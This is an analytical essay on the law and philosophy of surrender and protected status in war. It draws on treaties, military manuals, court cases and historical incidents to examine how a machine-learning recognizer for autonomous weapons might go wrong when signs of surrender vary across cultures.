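# How machines can recognize surrender and protected status across cultures

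## Protected status and the signs by which it is known

In the law of war, protected status makes it unlawful to attack a person. Soldiers who surrender have it, as do the wounded and sick, medical and religious personnel, and civilians. Soldiers have always had to judge this status, usually from a distance, by what someone does, wears or looks like, and these signs differ between cultures, armies and situations. Engineers now face the same problem because armed forces are developing weapons that act with less and less human supervision, and such weapons would need some way to tell whom to spare.

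The signs can fail even when both sides see them clearly. At daybreak on 21 November 1863, 180 Māori fighters still held the central redoubt at Rangiriri, a fortified position in the Waikato region of New Zealand, after repeated British assaults the day before. They raised a white flag. According to NZHistory's *British capture Rangiriri*, they wanted to negotiate, but the British took them prisoner. Another NZHistory entry says the defenders surrendered by mistake, because they thought a white flag on a British gunboat meant that the British wanted to talk. *Battle of Rangiriri*, from the University of Waikato, is more critical of the British, saying they "chose to interpret" the flag as surrender. The accounts disagree about whose mistake it was, and whether the British made one at all, but the two sides plainly gave the flag different meanings.

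Even within the European law of war, a white flag has two settled uses, as a request to talk under truce and as an offer to stop fighting for good.

### Four sources of protection

People who surrender are protected because of their conduct. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines surrender as a unilateral act by which members of armed forces clearly express, during battle, their intention to cease fighting. They may do so by raising their hands, discarding their weapons, showing a white flag, or "in any other suitable fashion", so the named gestures are only examples. Under Article 41 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, the protection holds only while the person abstains from hostile acts and does not try to escape.

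A second source is physical condition. Soldiers left defenceless by wounds, sickness, shipwreck or unconsciousness are hors de combat ("out of combat") without having to signal it. The category also includes people who have surrendered or been captured. The ICRC teaching case *United States, Surrendering in the Persian Gulf War* asks students whether the sick and wounded must make a formal gesture to count as hors de combat, which an unconscious soldier cannot do. In the case, an American division used plough blades to fill in Iraqi trenches during a 1991 assault. Students must also consider whether this was an unlawful attack on any wounded men in the trenches, whose condition would have been the same whether or not anyone above ground could see it.

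Medical and religious personnel are protected because of their role. Many of them belong to an army and wear its uniform, so they differ from the soldiers beside them in the work they do. A red cross armband is a sign of that role, and a medic who loses the armband is still protected.

Civilians are protected by default. Maya Brehm writes in *Targeting people* (2019), a policy note for the British disarmament group Article 36, that an attacker may in principle lawfully target only members of a state's armed forces and members of organized armed groups who have a continuous combat function. Everyone else is a civilian, immune from direct attack except while taking a direct part in hostilities. If there is doubt about a person's status, an attacker must presume that the person is protected.

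Civilians are protected by default and need not display anything to show their status. A recognizer (a learned system that judges from sensor data whether a person has a given status) would therefore reverse the rule if it treated people as unprotected whenever it found no evidence of protection. Article 36 sees a similar reversal in proposals to clear people out of a zone and let autonomous weapons operate there. Anyone who entered the zone might then have to prove that they were not a target, when the burden of proof belongs on the attacker.

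### Three kinds of sign

Here, a sign is anything observable that someone takes as evidence of a status. Signs get their meaning in different ways, and some depend on culture more than others.

Bleeding, limping and lack of movement are physical effects of injury rather than agreed signals, so culture has little influence on them. Culture may have more influence on how people show pain or fear, although the psychology text *World without Words* describes "remarkable" commonality across cultures in emotional expression and finds more cultural specificity in gestures. Ambiguity is a harder problem than cultural variation for physical signs, because several causes can produce the same appearance. A man lying still in a ditch may be unconscious, asleep, dead or aiming a weapon.

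Raised hands and white cloths work by convention. Gesture researchers use the word "emblem" for a gesture that has a set meaning in a community and can be used without speech. "Conventional gesture" is the safer term here, because "emblem" has a different meaning in the law of war. Conventional signs vary most, because they depend only on the habits of the people who use them. The philosopher Robert Sparrow observed in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015) that the actions that indicate surrender vary between countries and between types of military unit. A tank or a ship, for example, cannot surrender by raising its hands. The gesture is only partly arbitrary, since it shows that a person's hands are empty and moves them away from a weapon, which may be part of the reason so many people understand it.

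The red cross, red crescent and red crystal are protective emblems whose legal meaning states have set by treaty. Treaty rules also govern their shape and provide for optional light, radio and electronic signals. The rules are meant to let a soldier recognize a medic without knowing anything about the medic's country. Culture still affects which emblem is chosen and what the observer knows. But an army can teach its soldiers all three emblems, while no one can list every "any other suitable" way of surrendering.

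### One message in several forms, one form with several messages

Cultural differences in signs are of two sorts, and they tend to produce opposite errors.

Where the form of a signal varies, people express the same message by different acts. An observer who has only ever seen soldiers surrender with their hands up would probably not recognize the surrender of a unit whose members lay down their rifles and sit. This missed surrender is a false negative, and it harms the people trying to surrender.

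The same sign can mean different things in different places. In August 2021 a white flag in Afghanistan meant "anything but surrender", according to DW's *Afghanistan between defiance and despair*. The Taliban's own flag is white with the Islamic profession of faith in black, and their fighters displayed it on street patrols. An observer who relied on white cloth to identify surrender would have mistaken armed patrols for men giving up. This error, a false surrender reading or false positive, can endanger anyone who lowers their guard.

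American marines came close to that error at Khafji, a Saudi town near the Kuwaiti border, during the 1991 Gulf War. The Los Angeles Times' *Border Assault by Iraq* (1991) describes a platoon of Iraqi tanks approaching with their turrets pointing to the rear. Major Craig Huddleston went beyond the evidence when he said that the crews had locked their main guns and "quit the fight", but he warned his men not to presume a surrender. Barely ten minutes later, word came over the radio that the tanks were fighting Saudi forces. The American government's *Digest of United States Practice in International Law* (2005) rejects the suggestion that the Iraqis had feigned surrender, because a reversed turret is not a recognized sign of surrender. It is unclear what the crews meant by it, if anything.

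Two sides can also disagree about only part of what an act means. In May 1865 the Māori leader Wiremu Tāmihana made peace with a British commander at Tamahere. Pākehā (New Zealanders of European descent) described the act as a surrender, but *Te Maungarongo*, quoting the historian Evelyn Stokes, records that Tāmihana called it a covenant of peace in which both sides had laid down their arms. He and the British agreed that the fighting should stop but disagreed about what each owed the other. At Rangiriri, too, the difference was over terms, and 180 people lost their freedom because of it. Such confusion may still be less dangerous than it looks for a system that only has to identify people it must spare, because the law also protects an envoy who comes forward under a flag of truce.

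A given kind of variation only tends to produce a given kind of error. A soldier who has spent months seeing Taliban patrols carry white flags may not hold fire when someone waves one to surrender, in which case a difference in meaning has caused a missed surrender. Something similar happened to civilians at checkpoints in occupied Iraq. Guidance for American troops published in Middle East Quarterly warned that a palm turned towards a person means hello in Iraq, and that soldiers should stop a vehicle by holding the arm out, palm down, and moving it up and down. The details of the gesture are somewhat uncertain, because the story has circulated in several versions and Savage Minds' *How (Not) to Signal “Stop”* (2008) disputes one of them.

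The confusion itself is better documented. *Hearts and Minds*, based on Human Rights Watch's 2003 interviews with witnesses, victims' families and soldiers in Baghdad, named poor understanding of Iraqi hand gestures and a shortage of interpreters as causes of confusion that was sometimes fatal for civilians. Soldiers shouted contradictory orders in English, to stay in the car or to get out of it. The Christian Science Monitor's *What Iraq's checkpoints are like*, an American reporter's account from the passenger seat, says that Iraqi drivers often stepped on the gas because they were terrified and took the screaming for an order to leave. The driver was a civilian with full protection but no way of showing it, and the only evidence the soldiers could see was a car speeding up, which wrongly suggested a threat.

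### What a machine learns from examples

Most recognizers would be classifiers, programs that take an input and assign it to a category. Developers collect images or video clips, and people label each one "surrendering" or "not surrendering", so nobody needs to write a rule such as "both hands above the shoulders". The program gives each clip in this labelled training data a score between 0 and 1, and a training procedure gradually adjusts the program's internal settings to move the scores closer to the labels. Developers then set a threshold, such as 0.5, and any clip that scores higher counts as a surrender. With a lower threshold, the program misses fewer surrenders but wrongly counts more clips as surrenders, and a higher one does the reverse, but neither change makes the program better at telling the two cases apart.

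The accuracy of the labels depends on how well the labellers understand the scene. If footage of Rangiriri existed, a British labeller and a Māori labeller might well label it differently, and the training procedure would use either label as the correct answer.

The program usually starts to make errors when it is used outside the setting its examples came from. This difference between the data a system learned from and the data it receives in use is called distribution shift, and both kinds of cultural variation are instances of it. If *x* is what the sensors record and *y* is whether the person is surrendering, variation of form changes the probability of *x* given *y*, or what surrendering people look like. Variation of meaning changes the probability of *y* given *x*, or how likely it is that someone who looks like this is surrendering. Developers can reduce errors from variation of form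 by collecting examples from more places. More pictures of white flags will not resolve variation of meaning, because the same picture can have two correct labels. The program would need other information, such as where it is, who is present and what happened a minute earlier.

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label means. Suppose most of the clips labelled "surrendering" come from news footage shot after the capture, so armed guards appear in nearly all of them. A program could score very well by detecting guards, including in any test that drew on the same archive. But it would fail to recognize a soldier walking alone across open ground to surrender. Article 36 raises a related concern about "proxy indicators", the contours, features and gestures that stand in for people in a sensor's data. Detecting a firearm, for example, would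 not be enough to make the person holding it a lawful target, even in combination with data on clothing, gestures, height and location.

A system is well calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often it is right. If it gives 1,000 people a score of 0.9 for surrender and about 900 of them are surrendering, it is well calibrated at that level. A system that is well calibrated in one setting may not be in another. If 90 of every 100 training scenes with a raised white cloth show a surrender, a program could learn to give such scenes a score of 0.9. In a city full of white Taliban flags, the true figure might be one in 100. The program would still give 0.9, and an operator who looked only at that score would not know that anything had changed.

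### Signs, intentions or legal status

Critics of autonomous weapons have long argued that machines cannot detect the subtle cues that distinguish civilians from combatants, or fighters from people trying to surrender. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), which is more favourable to such weapons, still treats this as one part of the main objection to them. The dispute is partly about how well machines perceive, but it also depends on what they are supposed to recognize, and there are at least three possibilities.

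Sparrow holds that recognizing surrender is fundamentally a matter of recognizing an intention, because the signals vary and the two sides in a war may not share the same conventions. A machine could learn the signs, which are visible and which people can label fairly consistently, but he thinks this is not enough. At Khafji, according to the *Digest of United States Practice in International Law*, an Iraqi officer walked towards Coalition troops with his hands in the air, then drew a pistol from his boot and fired. He gave the sign of surrender without intending to surrender, which was perfidy, the crime of inviting an enemy's trust in a legal protection in order to betray it. A system that had learned only the sign would have had no way to represent the difference between that officer and an honest prisoner, although the soldiers facing him could not see it either until he drew the pistol.

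However, intention does not cover every protected person. An unconscious soldier intends nothing, and the frightened driver at a Baghdad checkpoint had no thought of surrendering, yet the law protects both. They share a legal status with a soldier who has sincerely put up his hands, which suggests teaching the machine to recognize that status directly. Article 36 doubts that this is possible, because categories such as hors de combat require value judgments in particular circumstances, and sensors do not easily capture the features that matter to those judgments.

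Developers have to decide whether a system should learn the signs, the intention behind them, or the legal status they establish. The decision has to come before any training because it determines whether the people labelling the data record what a person did, what that person meant by it, or whether attacking that person would have been lawful.

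## What treaties, military manuals and courts count as surrender

To train a recognizer to identify legal status, a developer needs people who can label examples by a legal test. Treaties define whom soldiers must not attack, but they contain very little about how such a person looks or behaves. Lawyers have filled in the rest of the test from military manuals and a small number of trials.

### The treaty rules

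Article 41 of Additional Protocol I forbids attacks on people whom the attacker recognizes as hors de combat or who "in the circumstances, should be recognized" as such. The term covers people who are in an enemy's power, who clearly express an intention to surrender, or who cannot defend themselves because of wounds or sickness.

The words "should be recognized" set an objective standard. A soldier who overlooks raised hands that he ought to have seen has no excuse under the article, and an armed force could hardly excuse itself by showing that its recognizer gave the man a low score. Because the standard applies "in the circumstances", however, an attack does not break this rule if smoke or darkness hid a sincere surrender so completely that no one could have recognized it. The legal category therefore depends partly on the observer. Someone who labels a clip months later, and can pause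 and enlarge it, is making a different judgment from the soldier on the spot.

The medieval code of chivalry obliged a knight to accept the surrender of another Christian knight, but not that of a common soldier or a non-Christian, according to *The Rule of Surrender in International Humanitarian Law* (Buchan, 2018). Modern treaties contain no such restriction. Article 23(c) of the Hague Regulations, adopted in 1899 and again in 1907, forbids killing or wounding an enemy who has put down his weapons or can no longer defend himself, and has "surrendered at discretion", meaning without conditions. Article 8(2)(b)(vi) of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, repeats the rule almost word for word and makes such a killing a war crime in wars between states. Laying down weapons is the only physical act that either provision names.

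The basic text for civil wars is Article 3, which is common to all four Geneva Conventions of 1949. According to the ICRC's *Commentary of 2016, Article 3* (2016), it protects soldiers who have given up their weapons and those who are out of combat because of illness, injury, detention or "any other cause". The last three words leave the category open, probably on purpose.

Customary law grows out of what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it, and it binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Rule 47 of the ICRC's study of customary law applies in both wars between states and civil wars, and covers much the same people as Article 41. Its wording is slightly weaker because it prohibits attacks on people "recognized as hors de combat" but omits Article 41's "should be recognized", although Buchan interprets state practice as including that idea as a test of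 reasonableness.

### Who has to give a sign

Under Article 50 of the same Protocol, soldiers must presume that a person is a civilian if there is doubt. Article 41 has no matching presumption for an enemy soldier who makes an unclear gesture. American military lawyers put the burden on that soldier. Their Law of Armed Conflict Deskbook, which Buchan quotes, requires a surrendering party to make its intentions "clear, unambiguous, and unequivocal". The reasoning is that combatants take part in the fighting at all times, so a combatant who wants to stop has to do something that shows it.

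A recognizer would therefore need two opposite defaults. An unknown man at a checkpoint is protected if there is no evidence either way, while an enemy rifleman in a trench remains a lawful target unless there is evidence of surrender or injury. Raised hands change the rifleman's legal status but not a civilian's. Buchan argues that civilians who take no part in the fighting cannot surrender, because they have nothing to give up. A strict labeller would have to mark a photograph of a farmer with his hands up as "not surrendering", and a program trained on that label alone might learn that the farmer was a lawful target. Labelling protection instead of surrender would avoid this mistake.

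The United States and the ICRC also disagree about who needs to surrender. In the ICRC's view, a civilian who fights from time to time regains protection during every pause, so he would not need to signal surrender then. The United States rejects this as a "revolving door". On its view, which Buchan calls controversial, a man who fights repeatedly may be a target even at home, and would have to surrender to be safe.

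An attacker generally has no duty to invite surrender before opening fire, however hopeless the enemy's position. The exception is for people who parachute from an aircraft in distress. Under Article 42, soldiers must not attack them during the descent and, if they land in enemy-held territory, must give them a chance to surrender unless they are plainly engaging in a hostile act. The article excludes airborne troops. A paratrooper and a pilot who has bailed out may look nearly identical from below, so an observer may need to know whether the aircraft was in distress to tell them apart.

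Human rights law may create a second exception. In *Suarez de Guerrero v Colombia* (1982), the United Nations Human Rights Committee found that Colombia had broken its obligations because its police had killed people apparently without warning them or giving them a chance to surrender. Some lawyers argue that a government has the same duty in a civil war wherever it has enough control to make arrests. Buchan finds the law too unsettled for a firm conclusion.

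Wounded people do not have to signal surrender to be protected, but they must be unable to defend themselves. Jean de Preux explained this in the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, which the Case Matrix Network quotes in its online digest of the evidence used to prove each element of a war crime. An injured man who is firing, or preparing to fire, may be attacked however badly hurt he is, so a program that identifies protected people by looking for blood could misclassify him.

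De Preux extended the same protection to an unarmed soldier whom the enemy surprises asleep. This is hard to reconcile with the view that combatants are lawful targets until they act to show otherwise. But Buchan accepts that a person can be "so utterly in the power of the opposing force" that an attack would be unlawful even without physical capture. This could cover some soldiers surprised asleep, though it is uncertain how widely it applies.

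### Buchan's three conditions

Military manuals nearly all forbid attacks on soldiers who have surrendered, but few explain how to surrender. To fill this gap, the scholar Buchan proposed a test with three conditions, all of which must hold. The test is not binding, but it has had some influence on practical guidance. For example, *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law* (Jasutis, Mikova and Cernejute, 2023) includes a three-stage test for effective surrender in an annex to its advice for soldiers.

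Buchan first requires a positive act that clearly shows a person no longer intends to take part in the fighting. Being surrounded and outgunned does not count, because it is not an act.

The opponent must also be reasonably able to notice the offer. Buchan asks whether a reasonable combatant would have noticed it in those circumstances. He thinks it may be unreasonable to expect this of someone attacking at speed and at night. But a commander who has the enemy pinned down may have to check with binoculars or night-vision goggles before attacking, provided that the delay does not compromise the military objective. Better equipment could therefore increase the duty to check for surrender.

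Nearly all of Buchan's examples concern conditions that limit visibility, such as darkness, distance, rough ground and bad weather. He does not discuss a soldier who sees a gesture clearly but does not know what it means. This omission is important for cultural differences because a "reasonable combatant" might be one who knows only his own army's customs or one who has made the effort to learn the enemy's.

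The American Law of War Manual adds that it must be feasible for the opposing force to accept the surrender, which means taking custody must be practical and safe. Jasutis and colleagues give the example of an anti-aircraft crew who shoot at one plane and put up their hands seconds before a second plane attacks. The second pilot has no practical way to land and take them prisoner. New Zealand's doctrine similarly allows troops to make surrendering enemies wait for a lull in the fighting or for reinforcements.

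De Preux was stricter in the 1987 commentary, writing that military necessity can never justify refusing an unconditional surrender. If the American rule is right, a gunner who sincerely raises his hands in plain sight may still not be protected, for reasons no picture of him would show. The rule still has limits. Buchan agrees with the scholar Adam Roberts that an American military lawyer was wrong to advise a helicopter crew in Iraq that men on the ground "cannot surrender to aircraft".

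Buchan's remaining condition is unconditional submission. Someone who has put up his hands must then obey reasonable orders to kneel, lie down, keep quiet or stand still, and he loses his protection if he refuses. According to the former head of the British army's legal services, when some Argentines had surrendered during the Falklands War of 1982 but others were still firing, British troops could stay where they were and require those who had surrendered to come forward, but could not order them into crossfire. Buchan says that showing an intention to surrender creates a presumption that the person is out of combat, which later conduct can rebut.

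The status lasts only as long as the conduct that supports it, and a program that judged single frames would miss much of that conduct. Buchan also leaves open what happens when prisoners do not understand the order. Drivers who did not understand the English orders shouted at Baghdad checkpoints were not refusing to comply when they failed to obey.

Buchan calls surrender a "legal exchange" of offer and acceptance, while the ICRC calls it a unilateral act. The two views are similar in practice, because Buchan holds that the enemy must accept any valid offer. Both treat surrender as unconditional, and the ICRC distinguishes it from capitulation, which is an agreement between the two sides. If the defenders of Rangiriri raised their flag to discuss terms, they had not surrendered under either definition.

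### An open list of signs

None of the treaties lists the acts that count as surrender. De Preux wrote that surrender on land is "not bound by strict formalities" and gave much the same examples as the ICRC's definition of surrender. He added that a soldier taken by surprise can raise his arms while still carrying a weapon. A recognizer that treated any visible rifle as proof of hostility would misclassify him.

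Jasutis and colleagues agree that there is "no definitive list of signs". They cite *Korbely v. Hungary* (2008), a European Court of Human Rights judgment, for the principle that a person must signal surrender clearly and unequivocally, by laying down arms and raising hands, or at least by raising hands. They suggest that a tank commander might signal surrender by pointing the main gun away and having the crew climb out, whereas the Iraqis at Khafji turned their guns away but kept driving.

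Raised hands and discarded weapons are widely accepted as signs of surrender. Buchan cites military manuals from the United States, France, Belgium, Cameroon, Benin and Chad that accept them, and considers the point settled. He found no such agreement about the white flag.

Cameroon teaches its instructors that the white flag is "the symbol of surrender of troops". Belgium and France list it beside raised hands and discarded weapons, and the Dominican Republic tells its soldiers that an enemy may use one to surrender. According to the United States manual, however, waving a white flag "technically is not a sign of surrender" and shows only a wish to negotiate. The Deskbook uses an incident at Goose Green in the Falklands to teach that whoever raises the flag has to come forward. Canada's code of conduct says the flag does "not necessarily" express an intent to surrender. Côte d'Ivoire uses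 the same qualification and adds that people often believe otherwise.

The United Kingdom's manual describes a request to communicate as "the only meaning that the white flag possesses" in the law of armed conflict. It adds that in practice the flag "has come to indicate surrender" when individual soldiers or small parties display it during an action.

Buchan concludes that the white flag is not a legally recognized way to surrender and that the manuals which accept it are wrong. His evidence may not support so firm a conclusion. Four of the eight states accept the flag outright and a fifth accepts it for small groups, while Canada and Côte d'Ivoire deny only that it always means surrender. It would be safer to call the law unsettled, and Buchan himself wants states to clarify it urgently. The split does not follow any obvious cultural line, since Cameroon and Côte d'Ivoire, both African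 countries with manuals in French, disagree.

Soldiers learn how to surrender from the same manuals that teach them how to recognize it, which is dangerous when opposing armies' manuals differ. A Belgian who waves a white cloth from a bunker may expect the shooting to stop, while an American opposite him may be waiting for somebody to walk out and talk. The protection for envoys only partly reduces this danger. It belongs to a person who crosses the battlefield to negotiate, and the other side may decline to receive him, so it does not obviously cover everyone who stays in the bunker.

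Unclear signs also make it harder to say what counts as perfidy. Article 37 of the Protocol forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means leading him to believe that the law entitles him to protection or obliges him to give it, with the intent to betray that trust. The article's examples are pretending to surrender or to negotiate under a flag of truce, pretending to be wounded or sick, pretending to be a civilian, and misusing the signs or uniforms of the United Nations or of states outside the war. Camouflage, decoys and false information are lawful ruses because they mislead the enemy without invoking any legal protection.

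When the Iraqi officer at Khafji raised his hands and then fired, his actions met both parts of the definition of perfidy. Buchan points out that an agreed definition of surrender would also clarify what counts as perfidy, although it would not make a feigned surrender easier to detect in advance.

### Retreat, aircraft and ships

The law allows attacks on soldiers who are running away, even though they may look less threatening than soldiers standing with their hands up. In 1991, American forces were criticized for attacking Iraqi troops retreating near the border between Kuwait and Iraq. The Defense Department replied in a report to Congress that a retreating force remains dangerous. It cited the 1950 retreat from the Chosin Reservoir in North Korea, in which a Marine division and attached troops, outnumbered four to one, defeated two Chinese armies that were trying to destroy them. The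 American manual adds that retreating soldiers may regroup, counterattack or take up new defensive positions.

The ICRC takes the same view, and notes that small units train to fire on a retreating enemy to discourage a counterattack. A recognizer that used "moving away" or "not shooting" as signs of surrender would therefore apply a different rule from the legal one, though its mistakes would at least tend to spare people.

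Pilots can't lay down their arms in flight. De Preux thought it "generally accepted" that an aircrew should signal surrender by waggling the wings and, if possible, opening the cockpit, perhaps with a radio message as well. Jasutis and colleagues, writing more than thirty years later, find no universally accepted standard. They advise pilots to announce their surrender by radio, jettison their weapons and lower the landing gear. Only the radio message appears in both lists, so an attacker who had learned one list could easily miss the surrender of a pilot following the other.

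A ship's crew traditionally signals surrender by ceasing fire and lowering the flag. Some authorities also expect the crew to stop the engines, answer the captor's signals and keep away from the guns.

### What judges have relied on

Judges have considered ambiguous signs of surrender more closely at sea than on land. In the *Pellworm* case (1922), the Privy Council, a British court of appeal, held that hauling down the flag was not a sufficient sign of surrender when the ship changed course at the same time. The court held that "no particular formality is necessary" and looked at whether the ship was conforming to the captor's will, in effect giving the ship's movements more weight than its flag.

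In May 1947, a British military court in Hamburg tried Helmuth von Ruchteschell, who had commanded German armed raiders in the North Atlantic between 1940 and 1942. The United Nations War Crimes Commission's report, *Trial of Helmuth von Ruchteschell*, records five charges, two of which accused him of firing on ships after they had indicated surrender. There was little authority on what such an indication should be, so the court heard evidence from a Royal Navy captain and a former German vice-admiral about their own navies' customs.

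The Case Matrix Network reproduces the points common to both men's evidence. The ship must stop its engines and answer any signal from the attacker, by pennant or lamp if the radio is not working. The crew must leave the guns and gather amidships to take to the lifeboats. They may hoist a white flag by day, and at night they should turn on all the ship's lights. The judge advocate, the court's legal adviser, said that stopping and switching on the navigation, masthead and deck lights was an unequivocal sign of surrender.

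Looking for the overlap between the two sides' customs is a sensible way to handle a cultural difference, and it helps establish what a reasonable opponent ought to know. Finding that overlap was probably easier with two European navies than it would be with a national army and a militia, whose customs might hardly overlap.

The judge advocate also advised that the court could convict von Ruchteschell even if he had received no signal, provided he had "deliberately or recklessly" made it impossible for the ship to send one. By that reasoning, an attacker must leave the enemy some means of surrendering and notice when they use it. This was advice in a single trial, not a settled rule, but it is clearly relevant to weapons that strike before anyone can react.

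Most of the digest's trials about fighting on land concerned people whose condition was not in serious doubt. In the trial of Günther Thiele and Georg Steinert, the evidence showed that a German unit had taken a wounded American officer prisoner while it was hiding from the troops who surrounded it. A captain ordered Lieutenant Thiele to kill the officer, Thiele passed the order on, and Steinert carried it out. Nobody had to interpret a gesture, because the officer was already a prisoner. The *Peleus* trial concerned the killing of survivors from a Greek steamship that a German submarine had sunk in March 1944. The victims were clinging to rafts and wreckage when the submarine opened fire with a machine gun.

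The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) held in its 2003 judgment against Milomir Stakić that people detained in the Omarska, Keraterm and Trnopolje camps were "automatically" hors de combat because they were in detention. The judges rejected a witness's testimony that detainees at Trnopolje could move about freely, because overwhelming evidence contradicted it.

The tribunal's 2000 judgment against Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat general, required more interpretation. Blaškić said that his men had reported enemy soldiers heading towards the town of Vitez by truck, drunk and excited. The judges found that these men were going home on leave, which was evidence that they were not preparing to fight there. They also relied on witnesses who described the armed Muslims around the village of Ahmići as about 120 volunteers who kept watch at night, mostly wore civilian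 clothes and had no barracks. The judges used this evidence to decide whether an attack had been justified, and did not treat leave or civilian clothes as signs of surrender. They were persuaded by information about where people were going and how they were organized, which a camera pointed at the truck would not have recorded.

The timing of a surrender can matter as much as its form. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights' *Case 11.137, Juan Carlos Abella, Argentina* (1997) arose from an attack by 42 armed people on a barracks at La Tablada, in Buenos Aires province, in January 1989. The fighting lasted about 30 hours. The Commission analyzed the army's recapture of the base separately from what happened after the attackers surrendered. The same person could be a lawful target before surrendering and protected afterward, so a label for that person would need to include a time.

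These rulings provide little material for training or testing a recognizer. Buchan found few reported cases in which a surrender during actual fighting had raised legal difficulties, so states have seldom had to decide exactly what counts as surrender. Courts also tend to see cases that leave witnesses, such as killings in camps or of prisoners, and a misread gesture in the middle of a battle may leave none. The manuals record what governments teach, which may not reflect what soldiers do under fire. The eight manuals that Buchan compares on the white flag come from Europe, Africa and the Americas. None comes from Asia or from a non-state armed group, although such groups fight in every civil war.

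## Surrender as a communicated intention

A rifleman with his hands up, a ship with its engines stopped and a tank crew sitting on the hull look very different, but they may all be surrendering. According to Sparrow, they have an intention in common. He writes about the ethics of autonomous weapons and leaves their legality to lawyers, which matters when comparing his account with the legal tests.

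### Three intentions

According to Sparrow, a soldier who surrenders intends to stop fighting and place himself under the enemy's control. He also intends to signal this so that the enemy perceives it, and to make it so plain that an enemy who missed it would be negligent or unreasonable.

A man who has decided to give up but stays hidden in a cellar has only the first intention. If he pushes a handkerchief through a grating, hoping somebody notices, he also has the second. He has all three when he leaves his rifle behind and walks into the open with his hands high, where nobody looking could honestly claim to have missed him. Sparrow adds the third intention because surrender does more than pass on information. A soldier who shouts that he is sick of the war may be telling the truth, but his enemies are still allowed to shoot him. Surrender obliges them not to, so the sign has to be one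 they have no excuse for ignoring.

The idea that communication depends on open intentions comes from the philosopher H. P. Grice, whose paper *Meaning* (1957) distinguished the way spots mean measles from the way three rings on a bus bell mean that the bus is full. Spots do not mean measles if the patient does not have measles, but three rings still mean "full" even if the conductor rang them by mistake. To mean something as the conductor does is, roughly, to intend to affect an audience by getting it to recognize that intention. A policeman who waves a car down needs the driver to understand him, while one who stands in front of the car does not.

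Grice's "Meaning" (1957) distinguishes natural signs, such as spots that mean measles, from signals people use to communicate, such as the rings of a bell that mean a bus is full. Blood on a tunic is a natural sign of injury, while a white cloth is a signal used to communicate surrender. Raised hands are partly both, because they signal surrender and also show that the hands are empty.

Sparrow's three nested intentions can explain what a terrified nineteen-year-old is doing when he throws up his hands, even if he has not rehearsed any of them. He is probably not thinking about whether the people aiming at him would be negligent. Grice met a similar worry about complexity by saying that he did not want to fill ordinary talk with "armies of complicated psychological occurrences". People rarely explicitly plan what they mean. Others presume that a person means what such an act normally conveys,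 and look to the context if there is doubt. If a man calls for a pump at a fire, for example, they can tell that he does not want a bicycle pump.

### How a sign changes a status

Sparrow calls surrender "performative", a term he takes from the philosopher J. L. Austin. In *How to Do Things with Words*, Austin pointed out that some utterances do things instead of reporting them. For example, a bride who says "I do" at her wedding is getting married by saying it. Sparrow says that indicating surrender likewise "just is surrender" if the conditions are right, and that it turns a legitimate target into an illegitimate one.

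Under Austin's conditions, people must accept a procedure that has a certain effect, the right people must use it in the right circumstances, and they must carry it out correctly and completely. They should also have the thoughts and intentions that the procedure calls for, and behave accordingly afterwards. If one of the procedural conditions fails, the act "misfires" and is void, as when someone who is already married goes through a wedding. An insincere act abuses the procedure but still takes effect, so a person who says "I promise" with no intention of keeping his word has still made a promise.

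Sparrow departs from Austin here, apparently without noticing. He names a genuine intent to stop fighting as the most obvious condition for surrender to take effect, so a feigned surrender would be void. Under Austin's scheme, it would be a real surrender made in bad faith. Suppose a soldier puts up his hands intending to draw a pistol, sees how many rifles are pointing at him, and changes his mind. In Sparrow's terms, he surrendered only when he changed his mind, though nobody could have seen the change. Austin's description seems better and is closer to Article 41, which depends on what a person expresses and does. The soldier's captors have no more right to shoot him before he changes his mind than after.

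Whether a soldier has surrendered therefore depends on more than his private state of mind. The gesture alone is not enough either, since a soldier who stretches his arms above a trench has not surrendered. The philosopher John Searle offers a formula for what connects intention and gesture. *What Is an Institution?* (Searle, 2007) argues that institutions rest on collectively accepted rules of the form "X counts as Y in C", which give an object, a person or a state of affairs X a special status Y in a context C. *Status functions and institutional facts* contrasts a knife, which works because of its physical structure, with a twenty-dollar bill, which works only because people accept it as money. Raised hands likewise protect a soldier only because armies accept a rule that someone who raises them in battle to show that he is giving up is no longer a target.

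A soldier does not decide whether an enemy's surrender meets the rule. In *Social Ontology* (2006), Searle says that facts such as a person's citizenship exist only because people believe in them, yet anyone who believes otherwise is mistaken. A soldier who sees a clear surrender and refuses to count it as one is mistaken in the same way.

Searle's formula fits some protected people better than others. In *Smith on Searle and Searle's Reply*, Barry Smith objects that a blip on a computer disk is a record of money and not money itself. A similar distinction applies to signs of protection. A rifleman gains protection partly by raising his hands, whereas a medic is already protected and the red cross armband only records that status.

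### Opponents who do not share a convention

Searle's rules depend on people accepting them, and enemies may not accept the same ones. Lewis's *Convention* (1969) gave the account of shared rules that *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes as still arguably the received view in philosophy. On this account, a regularity in how people in a population behave in a recurring situation is a convention if everyone conforms to it, expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform if the others do. Driving on the right is one example. Another is from Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone system used to cut off local calls after three minutes and residents got into the habit of letting the original caller ring back. Having the other person ring back would have worked almost as well, as long as everyone did it.

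Conventions like this can arise quickly without any agreement. Lewis devised a signalling game in which one player sees which of several situations holds and sends a signal, and the other must choose the action that suits the situation. In *David Lewis in the lab*, Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues (2018) had small groups play this game and found that they soon developed shared meanings for the signals. Soldiers on opposite sides have far fewer chances to learn, because they seldom meet the same opponents repeatedly and a soldier whose signal fails may be killed before he can try another. Theory also suggests that shared meanings are less likely to arise when some situations are more common than others, and in most battles an enemy who comes into view is probably not surrendering.

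Suppose a unit lays down its rifles and sits, as its own army taught it to do, in front of opponents who have never heard of the practice. The soldiers have all three of Sparrow's intentions, but they may not succeed in making a failure of recognition unreasonable. Austin would ask whether the procedure is accepted. In his example, a Christian husband in a Christian country tells his wife "I divorce you" but has not divorced her, because the people around him do not accept that procedure. By analogy, the soldiers' surrender would be void.

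If only the receiver's conventions determined what counts as surrender, an army could reduce the number of people it had to spare by teaching its soldiers fewer signs. If only the sender's did, soldiers could wrong an enemy by ignoring a signal they had no way of understanding. Searle's formula does not resolve this problem because it does not specify whose acceptance makes up the context C. The legal standard of reasonableness offers a middle course, if a reasonable opponent is one who has made some effort to learn the enemy's customs.

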